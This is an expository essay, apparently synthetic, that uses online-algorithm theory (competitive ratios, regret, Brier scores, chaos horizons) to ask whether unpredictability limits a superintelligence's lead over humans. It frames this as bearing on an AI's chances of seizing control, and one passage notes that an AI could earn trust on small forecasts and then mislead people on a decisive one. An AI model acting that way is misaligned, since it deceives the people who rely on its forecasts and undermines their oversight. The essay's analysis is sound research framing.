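# Whether irreducible uncertainty about the future caps a superintelligence's advantage over humans

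## The question and the terms it needs

No agent, however intelligent, can know everything about the future. Weather, elections, markets and the choices of rivals all seem to contain some uncertainty that further thought would not remove, and computer scientists have proved theorems about how much such uncertainty must worsen any decision-maker's results. The question is whether these limits cap the advantage over humans of a superintelligence, meaning an agent with far more cognitive ability than any human but still subject to physical law. If nobody can foresee part of the future, a superintelligence has no advantage in predicting that part, and it might outperform people by only a little despite reasoning far better. Or people might use the evidence they already have so poorly that the unforeseeable part hardly limits a superintelligence's advantage.

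The answer affects how dangerous an AI system would be if it tried to take control from people. AI Impacts argues in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that humans might not be at much of a disadvantage if they are already close to the best possible performance in many skills, but would be at a serious disadvantage if they are far from it in important ones.

### Laplace's intelligence

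In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could calculate the future from them. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

Laplace thought that chance was only a name for human ignorance, and he drew his best evidence from astronomy. A comet that terrified Europe in 1456, when it looked like a sign from heaven, returned in 1531, 1607 and 1682. Edmond Halley recognised the last three appearances as the same body and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun in April 1759. Laplace held that a molecule of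 air follows a path just as regular as a planet's, but he thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had imagined.

Laplace's intelligence starts with a complete and exact description of the present, which a superintelligence could not get by reasoning alone. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers the most extreme agent that physics allows, one with arbitrarily large computing power and memory. Even this agent has to measure the world with instruments of finite precision, and quantum mechanics further limits what any instrument can reveal. Its picture of the present is therefore approximate, and in some systems small errors in that picture grow until a detailed forecast is worthless. This holds even if the exact present does fix the future. Heninger and Johnson chose the extreme case because whatever such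 an agent cannot do, no weaker agent can do either.

The fact that humans cannot predict something today does not show that no agent could. People in 1456, for example, could not predict the comet because their astronomy was not advanced enough.

### Two measures of what ignorance costs

Computer scientists call a problem *online* when the agent must make each decision before it knows the later inputs. Sleator and Tarjan (1985) studied an example in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*. A program keeps records in a list and searches it from the front, so finding the fifth record takes five steps. After each search, the program may move the record it found closer to the front without adding to the step count. Ideally, the records users will ask for next would be near the front, but the program does not know which those are.

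The *clairvoyant optimum*, or offline optimum, is the best result available to someone who knew the whole future, here the full sequence of requests. The *competitive ratio* is the worst-case ratio of the work an online agent does to the work done in that optimum. An agent with a competitive ratio of 2 never does more than twice the work a clairvoyant would have done. Sleator and Tarjan proved this guarantee for a very simple rule, which moves each record to the front of the list after it is used. For a list that starts empty, knowing every future request would therefore save at most half the work this rule does.

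The competitive ratio is still the standard measure. *When to Match* (2026), on the timing of matches between participants who arrive in a market one after another, compares its policy with an "omniscient offline benchmark" and proves that the policy's cost is at most twice the benchmark's. *The relative worst-order ratio applied to paging* (Boyar, Favrholdt and Larsen, 2007) stresses that the offline optimum's advantage comes from information that no online agent has, whereas an exact method beats a quick approximate one by doing more computing. A superintelligence would lack that information even with unlimited computing power, because it would still be an online agent.

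*Regret* is a gentler measure: an agent's total loss minus the loss of the best option in a fixed set, judged in hindsight. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) introduces it with a guessing game. In each round an opponent secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player pays the squared difference. After T rounds, with guesses x₁, x₂, … and true numbers y₁, y₂, …, the regret is

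Σ(xₜ − yₜ)² − minₓ Σ(x − yₜ)²

where the second term is the loss from repeating the single best number x in every round. The definition needs no assumption about where the numbers come from, so it works even when the opponent picks them to do harm. Orabona counts a strategy as successful if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which means that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

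An agent can have low regret and still have high loss. Suppose that a fair coin determines each number, 0 for tails and 1 for heads. A player who knows this guesses 0.5 every time and has a loss of 0.25 per round, or 25 over a hundred rounds. If 55 of the tosses come up heads, the best fixed guess in hindsight is 0.55, which would have given a loss of 24.75, so the player's regret is 0.25. A clairvoyant would have guessed every toss correctly and had zero loss, compared with the player's 25. Regret can be negative when an agent spots a pattern that no single option in the fixed set exploits.

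### The floor and the headroom

The *floor* is the lowest expected loss any agent could reach with a given body of information and a given set of actions. Unlike the previous two measures, it shows how well a superintelligence could do. No physical agent can reach the clairvoyant optimum, and the best fixed option may be easy to beat. In Orabona's game, if the opponent draws the numbers independently from a distribution the player knows, the best guess is the mean, and the expected loss per round is the distribution's variance. Better reasoning can't lower that loss. The uncertainty that remains at the floor is *irreducible uncertainty*, also called aleatoric uncertainty or irreducible error.

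*Headroom* is the distance between human performance and the floor. AI Impacts uses the same word for the gap between human ability and the best possible ability, which is a ceiling when one measures skill and a floor when one counts losses. It illustrates the idea with games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, since almost every child learns to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and the best machine has beaten the best human since 1997. Pinball also leaves a planner little headroom, but there the reason is that nobody can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces, so a superintelligence could plan the next shot little better than a human. Poor human results therefore don't show that headroom is large, because people can do badly at a task and still do about as well as anyone could.

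The headroom also depends on which humans we mean. A lone amateur has more headroom than a trained team, and a team with good software has even less. Much of the dispute about superintelligence concerns people who have their own AI tools.

Write H for the expected loss of the humans, S for that of the superintelligence and F for the floor. The superintelligence's lead is H − S, and

H − S = (H − F) − (S − F)

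The lead equals how far humans are above the floor minus how far the superintelligence is above it. Since S cannot be lower than F, the lead cannot exceed H − F, which is the headroom. This limit depends on F being the same for both sides, which requires that they have the same information and choose among the same actions. Under that condition, a superintelligence, however powerful, can gain at most what people lose through their own mistakes.

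### A worked example with rain

Forecasting shows this most clearly, because forecasters have a standard measure of loss. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score as a common standard for grading weather forecasts. The original version gives twice the modern value for yes-or-no events.

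If the true chance of rain, given everything the forecaster can observe, is p, and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the floor, and (q − p)² is the penalty for misjudging the chance. The penalty is zero when the forecaster states the true probability.

Now suppose a town where half the days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance. Everyone can see the morning sky, which indicates the kind of day it is, but only some people know how to interpret it.

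| Forecaster | Says on 90% days | Says on 10% days | Expected Brier score | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the long-run average | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Reads the sky but hedges | 80% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Reads the sky but overstates | 100% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Reads the sky perfectly | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Clairvoyant | the actual outcome | the actual outcome | 0 | below it |

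A superintelligence that looks at the same sky can lead someone who knows only the average by at most 0.16. It would still trail the clairvoyant by at least 0.09, and reasoning cannot close that gap. Its lead over someone who reads the sky reasonably well but hedges, or is a little too sure, is at most 0.01. The humans in these two comparisons face the same weather and the same floor, and differ only in how much of the available skill they have already acquired. We therefore cannot work out how large a superintelligence's lead would be from a limit on prediction alone.

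All these figures are expected values. One in ten of the rainy-looking days stays dry, and on those days the perfect reader of the sky scores 0.81, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by the neighbour who always says 50%. The better forecaster is therefore reliably ahead only over many days.

Better instruments change the sum. Suppose that a satellite lets its owner sort the days into ones with a 99% chance of rain and ones with a 1% chance. The floor for the owner falls to about 0.01. A superintelligence with the satellite would then lead a human who reads the sky perfectly by about 0.08, although that human has no headroom at all on the old information. If the two sides have different floors, F_H for the humans and F_S for the superintelligence, the relation becomes

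H − S = (H − F_H) + (F_H − F_S) − (S − F_S)

The new middle term is the advantage from knowing more or being able to do more. It shrinks again if the humans also get a satellite.

Actions can move the floor, just as information can. Unlike a forecaster, who can only state a probability, a pinball player can act on the ball. AI Impacts notes that a machine could still beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. Neither method requires the machine to foresee bounces that no one can predict.

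People disagree about how large these terms are in practice. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, hold that humans are already near the floor in many tasks that matter, including forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, see little room for improvement in long-range prediction and strategy, but expect AI to gain a large advantage in shorter-term work such as engineering. Others believe that much headroom remains or that a superintelligence could create more. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence,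 because humans are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

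## What worst-case bounds say about one agent's lead over another

A superintelligence would still be an online agent, so the theorems about competitive ratios and regret apply to it. Whether they keep it close to human performance depends on what they limit, which is easiest to see by deriving one theorem of each kind.

### Renting or buying skis

A skier who does not know how long the season will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them once for B. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) treats this as a model of any choice between a one-time investment and a recurring payment, such as a lease or a subscription.

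For a season of k days, the lowest possible cost with perfect foresight is the smaller of k and B, achieved by renting throughout a short season or buying on the first morning of a long one.

Suppose the skier doesn't use randomness to decide when to buy. Their rule is then a number x, the day on which they will buy if the season is still going. Computer scientists test such a rule by imagining an adversary who knows it and picks the worst possible season. The adversary ends the season on day x, just after the purchase. The skier has rented for x − 1 days and then bought skis for a single day's use, at a total cost of x − 1 + B.

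If x is at most B, the clairvoyant would have rented for all x days, and the ratio of the two costs is

(x − 1 + B)/x = 1 + (B − 1)/x

This is smallest when x is as large as possible, at x = B. If x is at least B, the clairvoyant would have paid B, and the ratio (x − 1 + B)/B is smallest when x is as small as possible, again at x = B. The adversary can therefore always force a ratio of at least

(2B − 1)/B = 2 − 1/B

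For skis that cost 10, that is 1.9. A skier who never buys does worse, because the adversary can make the season as long as they like.

Buying on day B achieves this ratio exactly. This is the break-even rule, under which the skier rents until one more day's rent would bring the total up to the price of the skis. In a season shorter than B days, the skier pays the same as the clairvoyant. In a season of B days or more, the skier pays 2B − 1 and the clairvoyant pays B.

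A skier can do better by choosing at random when to buy, provided that the adversary cannot see the result of that choice. When skis cost 2, the break-even rule has a ratio of 1.5. Suppose the skier instead buys on day 1 with probability 1/3 and on day 2 with probability 2/3. A one-day season then costs the skier 4/3 on average, compared with 1 for the clairvoyant. A longer season costs the skier 8/3 on average, compared with 2 for the clairvoyant. The ratio is 4/3 either way, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one season over another. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (2026) describes the best random rule as an "equalizer" for this reason.

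*The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) gives the probability of buying on each day for any price. For skis that cost 10, the resulting ratio is about 1.54, and it rises towards e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, as the price grows. Karlin, Manasse and McGeoch had earlier obtained the same figure for related problems in computer memory, in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*. *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a machine learning system that trained against worst-case seasons and learned a strategy extremely similar to the optimal random one.

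These random rules keep the ratio low only on average. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) considers an adversary who ends the season halfway to the break-even day. A skier using the best random rule then has more than a one-in-three chance of paying over twice the optimum, which never happens under the break-even rule.

### Predicting coin flips

The simplest game for studying regret is to predict the tosses of a fair coin and count the mistakes. The comparison set contains two options, which the literature calls "experts", one that always predicts heads and one that always predicts tails. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so every learner, whether a child or a superintelligence, makes T/2 mistakes on average over T tosses.

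One of the two experts will usually do better than that, because most sequences of tosses don't split evenly. Four tosses can fall in 16 ways. The better expert makes no mistakes in 2 of them, one mistake in 8 and two mistakes in 6, for an average of 1.25. The learner makes 2 mistakes on average, so the expected regret is 0.75.

For longer games, let H be the number of heads. The better expert makes T/2 − |H − T/2| mistakes, so the learner's expected regret is the average distance of H from T/2. The standard deviation of H is √T/2. For a bell curve, which H approximates when T is large, the average distance from the middle is √(2/π) standard deviations. The expected regret is therefore about

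(√T/2) × √(2/π) = √(T/(2π))

Over 10,000 rounds, the learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average and the better expert makes about 4,960, so the learner's regret is about 40. Since every learner has this much regret on average over all possible sequences of coin flips, every learner must have at least this much on some sequence, which an adversary could choose.

An adversarial sequence can cause hardly more regret than fair coin flips do. In *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022) give a method whose regret over T rounds never exceeds √(T/(2π)) + 1.3, whatever the sequence. Their method builds on an algorithm that Thomas Cover published in 1967. In each round, Cover's learner bets on the trailing expert with probability equal to that expert's chance of finishing ahead if fair coin flips decided all the remaining rounds, counting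 a tie as half a win.

With N experts who all guess at random, the best of them is simply the luckiest, and more experts mean more chances of great luck. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that for large T and N the learner's expected regret approaches

√((T/2) ln N)

A standard method called Hedge gives more weight to experts with better records. Over 10,000 rounds against any adversary, it limits regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best expert, to about 152 with a hundred experts and 263 with a million.

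### Why neither bound caps a lead

Both bounds measure how far an agent falls behind someone with hindsight, which can be very different from how far it falls behind another agent. In the coin game, every learner expects to make 5,000 mistakes, 40 more than the better expert, so no learner has an expected lead over any other.

If the sequence instead alternates between heads and tails for 10,000 rounds, each expert makes exactly 5,000 mistakes. A learner who guesses at random also expects 5,000, so their expected regret is zero. An agent that notices the pattern makes almost no mistakes, about 5,000 fewer than the learner. So regret doesn't measure one agent's lead over another, since it can be 40 when nobody has a lead and zero when one agent is about 5,000 ahead.

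The random guesser has no regret in the second game because the comparison set contains only two options, and "alternate" is not one of them. If the set instead held every program 1,000 bits long, ln N would be about 693 and the regret bound would be about 1,860 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. A learner that met this bound would pick up any pattern that one of those programs predicts well. But Hedge would have to run 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs in every round, which no physical computer could do.

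Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a more achievable standard. Their agent considers only the hypotheses it can compute within a set amount of time. It keeps testing any that predict a higher reward than it expects to get, and follows those whose predictions hold up. Suppose this agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of some distant binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. If it cannot calculate those digits in time, it learns to value the bet at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. An agent with enough computing power to calculate each digit would bet only when the digit was 1, and would average 0.8. The slower agent therefore earns a quarter less, even though it makes the best use of its own abilities.

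The bounds also describe the worst input, which may be rare or may never occur. Suppose that skis cost 10 and that nine in ten seasons at a resort last 2 days, while the rest last 100.

| Skier | Cost of a 2-day season | Cost of a 100-day season | Average cost | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the break-even rule and buys on day 10 | 2 | 19 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Knows the odds and buys on day 3 | 2 | 12 | 3.0 | 4 |
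| Clairvoyant | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 1 |

The skier who knows the odds but has no foresight cannot tell on the first morning which kind of season it will be, so they rent. If there is still skiing on the third morning, the season must be a long one, and they buy. This removes 0.7 of the 0.9 difference in average cost between the break-even rule and the clairvoyant. The remaining 0.2 comes from the two days of rent they pay in long seasons before they can tell the season is long, and no amount of intelligence would eliminate it. In the terms of the previous section, 3.0 is the floor for anyone who knows only the odds.

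The better-informed skier has a much worse competitive ratio, 4 against 1.9. An adversary could end the season on day 3, when that skier has paid 12 and a clairvoyant would have paid 3. No season at this resort ends on day 3, but the competitive ratio doesn't depend on how likely an input is. Ravichandran (2026) makes the same criticism for a related family of problems in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, writing that the worst-case view is often too pessimistic, particularly when the hard cases are "pathological or brittle".

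Even a very weak clue changes the bound. Cardas and colleagues give the skier a single signal, which contains no message and arrives at a random moment between the start and end of the season. Its timing is useful because an early signal is more likely in a short season. The break-even time is the time it takes for the total rent to equal the purchase price. One simple rule is to rent for good if the signal comes within the first 12% of the break-even time, and to buy at the break-even time if it comes between 12% and 37%. If it has not come by 37%, the skier buys then. This lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.49, compared with 1.58 for random choice without a signal. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* shows that knowing just the average length of the season can also lower the ratio.

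Worst-case analysis puts one limit on a lead. No agent can pay less than the clairvoyant, so a person who follows the break-even rule never pays more than 1.9 times what a superintelligence with the same options would pay for the same season. The limit wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that could build its own skis. It is fairly tight for rent-or-buy, but in many other problems it is so loose that it hardly matters.

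### Comparing two online agents directly

One such problem is *paging*. A computer has a small fast memory that holds k pages of data and a large slow one that holds the rest. A fault occurs when a program needs a page that is not in the fast memory. The computer must then fetch that page and discard something to make room. A sensible rule, least-recently-used, discards the page that has gone longest without use. A crude one, flush-when-full, empties the whole fast memory each time it runs out of space.

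*Relative Worst-Order Analysis* (Boyar, Favrholdt and Larsen, 2018) points out that the sensible rule never causes more faults than the crude one on any sequence of requests, and usually causes fewer. Yet both have a competitive ratio of k, so with room for a thousand pages (k = 1,000), the ratio guarantees only that either rule will cause at most about a thousand times as many faults as the optimum.

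An algorithm can gain foresight without improving its competitive ratio. Boyar and colleagues describe a version of least-recently-used that is given the next few requests and avoids discarding any page they include. This helps a great deal in practice, but the competitive ratio is still k, because an adversary can repeat each request so many times that the preview contains only copies of the current one.

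To avoid such results, some researchers compare two online agents with each other instead of with a clairvoyant. In *relative worst-order analysis*, each rule faces the same collection of requests, but in whichever order is worst for that rule, and the researcher compares the two totals. By this measure, flush-when-full causes up to 2k/(k + 1) times as many faults as least-recently-used, or nearly twice as many when the memory is large. Plain least-recently-used causes up to 10 times as many faults as a version that sees nine requests ahead, if the memory holds at least ten pages. The method can also reverse a ranking based on competitive ratios. Retrospective least-recently-used has a slightly worse ratio than the ordinary version, k + 1 instead of k, but comes out ahead in the direct comparison and causes slightly fewer faults in experiments.

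*Bijective analysis* compares two rules over every possible input of a given length. It pairs the first rule's inputs one-to-one with the second's, and the first rule is at least as good if some pairing exists in which it never does worse. This is equivalent to ranking each rule's results from worst to best and comparing them rank by rank. Often neither rule wins at every rank, so Angelopoulos, Renault and Schweitzer (2016), in *Stochastic dominance and the bijective ratio of online algorithms*, allow one rule to do worse than the other by up to some factor.

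Angelopoulos and colleagues apply their measure to a problem in which k vehicles must travel to calls that arrive one at a time. The greedy rule always sends the nearest vehicle. When the calls lie along a line, its competitive ratio is infinite, because an adversary can keep one vehicle shuttling back and forth while a better-placed one never moves. In the experiments they cite, however, the greedy rule does about as well as, or only slightly worse than, a far more elaborate method with a strong worst-case guarantee. Under their measure, the greedy rule is within 2k times the optimum.

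These methods show that two agents with the same worst-case ratio can perform very differently. We cannot use them to estimate how large a superintelligence's lead would be, because the researcher has to know both agents' rules in full, and nobody knows what rule a superintelligence would follow.

### Matching a forecaster by following it

Regret theory also provides the best mathematical argument that people could keep up with a superintelligence. If the superintelligence is one of the experts in the comparison set, a learner with low regret does almost as well as it does. The learner only has to see the superintelligence's forecasts and weight them according to its record, without understanding how it works.

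Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, studied a learner who hears probability forecasts from K advisers before making each forecast of their own. They proved that the learner can keep their total Brier loss at most ln K above the best adviser's at every point, whatever happens, and that no method can guarantee a smaller gap. This bound uses Brier's original scale. On the modern scale for yes-or-no questions, the gap is half as large, (ln K)/2, as V'yugin and Trunov (2021) also find in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*.

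The method starts by giving every adviser the same weight. After each outcome, the learner multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−2 × loss), so advisers who do badly lose influence quickly. If adviser i has weight wᵢ and forecasts fᵢ, the learner's own forecast is

f = ½ + ¼ ln( Σ wᵢ e^(−2(1 − fᵢ)²) / Σ wᵢ e^(−2fᵢ²) )

The purpose of this formula is to make the learner's value of e^(−2 × loss) at least as large as the weighted average of the advisers' values, whether the answer turns out to be yes or no. Multiplying these inequalities together over all the rounds gives

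e^(−2 × learner's total) ≥ (1/K) Σ e^(−2 × adviser's total) ≥ (1/K) e^(−2 × best adviser's total)

Taking logarithms then gives the result: the learner's total is at most the best adviser's total plus (ln K)/2.

With two advisers, such as a person's own judgement and an AI, the total gap is at most 0.35, however long the game lasts. Over a thousand questions, that adds at most 0.00035 to the person's average Brier score.

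Over a hundred days in the town from the earlier rain example, a resident who always says 50% would fall 16 points behind an AI that reads the sky perfectly. Suppose the resident instead uses the weighting method, and 2 of the first 20 days go against the AI's forecasts, as expected when each day has a 10% chance of doing so. By then the AI has lost 1.8 points and the resident's own judgement would have lost 5, so the weight on that judgement has fallen from 50% to less than 0.2%. The resident now forecasts almost exactly as the AI does and will never be more than 0.35 points behind it.

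Vovk and Zhdanov tested the method on forecasts they calculated from bookmakers' odds. One test covered 6,473 English football matches and eight bookmakers, and the other 10,087 tennis matches and four bookmakers. In both, the method's total loss stayed close to that of whichever bookmaker was best at the time, although the best bookmaker in the football data kept changing and some bookmakers did poorly.

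The gap stays constant because a forecaster can hedge between advisers, and the Brier score rewards hedging. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) explains that a constant gap is possible only for scores with a property of this kind, called mixability. Someone who must choose one of two actions and is scored on the number of mistakes cannot hedge this way, so the square-root bound applies again. Even then, with two advisers, a good method limits the gap to about 41 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

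If this guarantee held everywhere, a superintelligence would have almost no lead over people who could consult it. Its forecasts would become part of their information and lower their floor nearly to its own. But the guarantee requires that people see the forecasts and observe the losses, that the rounds repeat, and that the world does not react to what people do.

An AI that competes with people, for example as a trader, has good reason to keep its forecasts private, and people can't follow forecasts they never see. V'yugin and Trunov extend the method to advisers who forecast only some of the time, such as models of electricity demand that each cover one season. The guarantee then applies only to the rounds in which the adviser makes a forecast. If an AI shared its forecasts about the weather but not about its rivals, people could match it only on the weather.

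People must also find out how well each adviser did. A forecast about the year 2060 adds nothing to anyone's record until then. The guarantees are weaker when people learn only the result of the option they chose, and not what the others would have brought. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a bound for one popular method that works out at about 310 mistakes in 10,000 rounds with two options. The corresponding bound for Hedge, which uses the results of both options, is 59.

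Repetition matters because a new adviser has no track record. Suppose that on the first question a person's own estimate is 0%, the AI says 100%, and the AI is right. With equal weights the person says 50% and loses 0.25, while the AI loses nothing. That loss becomes negligible over many rounds, but if there is only one decisive question, the person can't make it up. Varying stakes cause the same problem. If one question can count as much as a thousand ordinary ones, the guarantee allows a gap a thousand times larger, about 350 points. An AI could then earn trust on small questions and mislead people on the one that mattered, without breaking the guarantee.

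The last condition is that the agent's choices do not affect later outcomes, though in practice they often do. Ordinary regret measures how much better a different choice would have done if everything else had stayed the same. Ravichandran gives an example that can be pictured as two jobs. One always pays 0.1 a day. The other pays 1/T on the first day a person does it, 2/T on the second, and so on, reaching 1 on day T. With T at 1,000 days, the steady job earns 100 in total and the improving one about 500. Yet someone who always works the steady job has zero regret, because on any given day a first attempt at the other job would have paid only 0.001.

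Arora and colleagues therefore define *policy regret*, which compares what the learner earned with what another course of action would have earned, given how the opponent would have responded to it. They prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every possible opponent. An opponent could, for example, punish the learner forever for a particular first move, and no later choice would help. The learner's ordinary regret would still be zero, since every later option would be equally bad. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of past rounds, a learner can regain a guarantee by sticking with each choice long enough to see its full effect. The guarantee that Arora and colleagues obtain is weaker than the one for ordinary regret, because policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026)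 also studies opponents with limited memory.

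## Uncertainty that no agent can remove

Competitive ratios and regret measure how much worse an agent does because it doesn't know the future, whatever the reason for its ignorance. The reason matters when we compare two agents, because a superintelligence could overcome some kinds of ignorance but would share others with everyone else.

A forecast can go wrong in at least four ways. The outcome may not be determined in advance. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, for example, nothing determines beforehand when a radioactive atom will decay. Heat adds similar noise, because it is the random motion of more atoms than any instrument could track. The system may be chaotic, so that errors too small to measure grow until they ruin the forecast. The forecaster may lack data that someone else has. Or they may have the data but too little computing power to work out what it implies.

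Quantum randomness is the same for every agent, and in practice so is most thermal noise. A superintelligence might have far more data and computing power than humans, but chaos limits the benefit of better data.

### Missing data and missing computation

Information theorists measure uncertainty with *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If the possible outcomes of an event Y have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its entropy in bits is

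H(Y) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has none. The *conditional entropy* H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the data X. Extra data Z can lower it but never raise it:

H(Y|X, Z) ≤ H(Y|X)

In the town from the rain example, people with different information face different amounts of uncertainty about the same rain. Someone who knows only the long-run average faces 1 bit of uncertainty a day, someone who reads the sky perfectly faces 0.47 bits, and the owner of the satellite faces 0.08 bits.

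Shannon's measure assumes an observer who draws every conclusion the data allow, however much computing that takes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and limits the observer to a set V of predictive models. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X, written H_V(Y|X), is the lowest average penalty that any model in V achieves, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This equals Shannon's conditional entropy if V contains every possible model, and is at least as high if V is smaller.

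Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with coded messages intercepted from an opponent. An agent with unlimited computing power could decipher them, so by Shannon's measure the coded text contains as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does. An analyst who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it. Deciphering the messages gives the analyst usable information without any new data.

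We can split the observer's uncertainty into two parts:

H_V(Y|X) = H(Y|X) + [H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X)]

The first part is the floor for anyone with the data X, measured with this penalty instead of the Brier score. The part in brackets is what the observer loses through limited reasoning, which is part of the headroom. A superintelligence could reduce that loss by thinking, but it would need more data to lower the floor.

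The bracket can be very wide. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks like noise. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, someone who knows the program but not the seed faces only 256 bits of uncertainty by Shannon's measure, because the seed determines the whole sequence. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, for observers with realistic limits on computing time, such a sequence contains almost as much uncertainty as true noise of the same length, here nearly a million bits. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe.

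A superintelligence might not be able to predict the sequence either. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried 10³⁰ per second would need about 10⁴⁷ seconds to get through them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the generator or steal the seed.

Most data contain patterns as well as noise. To separate the two, Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within the observer's time limit, and look for the one that describes the data in the fewest bits, counting the program's length and the bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. They call the program's length *epiplexity*. It measures how much structure this observer can learn from the data, which is almost none for a pseudorandom sequence.

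Other simple rules produce a lot of structure. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power would run the rules, but a limited observer can instead learn the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and predict what happens when they collide. Chaotic systems produce both noise and structure, so an observer may be unable to predict the exact state far ahead but still learn how often each state occurs.

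### The horizon formula

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different results. While the difference between them is still small, it grows exponentially. If the forecaster's starting error is δ₀, the error after time t is about

δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the growth rate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

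T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurement has diminishing returns because the prediction horizon grows only logarithmically with precision. Cutting the starting error to a tenth adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon. Adding twice as much requires cutting the error to a hundredth, and adding three times as much requires cutting it to a thousandth.

Real forecasters also have imperfect models. *HealDA* (2026), on AI weather forecasting, splits the growth rate into the system's own λ and an extra amount caused by errors in the model. Better reasoning can remove the extra amount and better instruments can reduce δ₀, but no forecaster can change λ without intervening in the system.

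The formula also shows when chaos doesn't matter. AI Impacts gives the example of the Earth's mantle, where the slow churning of rock drives earthquakes and may be chaotic. The mantle's *Lyapunov time* 1/λ, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7, is probably at least 100,000 years, so its chaos puts no practical limit on forecasts for the next century. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because conditions inside a fault are hard to measure.

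### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts works through the formula for a simplified game of pinball. The ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose that the ball's path misses the centre of a disk by a distance b. It then strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path changes this angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by 2dθ. By the time it has travelled the distance L to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

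2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db

So the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹² to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. The player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
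| 1,000 times smaller | 7.6 |
| The size of an atom, 1,000 times smaller again | 11.9 |
| 1,000 times smaller than an atom | 16.2 |

Each row adds ln 1,000/ln 5, or about 4.3, bounces. If a person can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and a superintelligence can place it to within an atom's width, the superintelligence is a million times more precise but can predict less than four times as far ahead.

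AI Impacts regards 12 bounces as the limit for any intelligence because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact speed. But the principle allows far more precision for something as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could in theory start with an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, small enough to predict about 22 bounces, though the vibration of the atoms in the disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. The uncertainty principle therefore doesn't set the limit at 12, but the correction hardly helps the player, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

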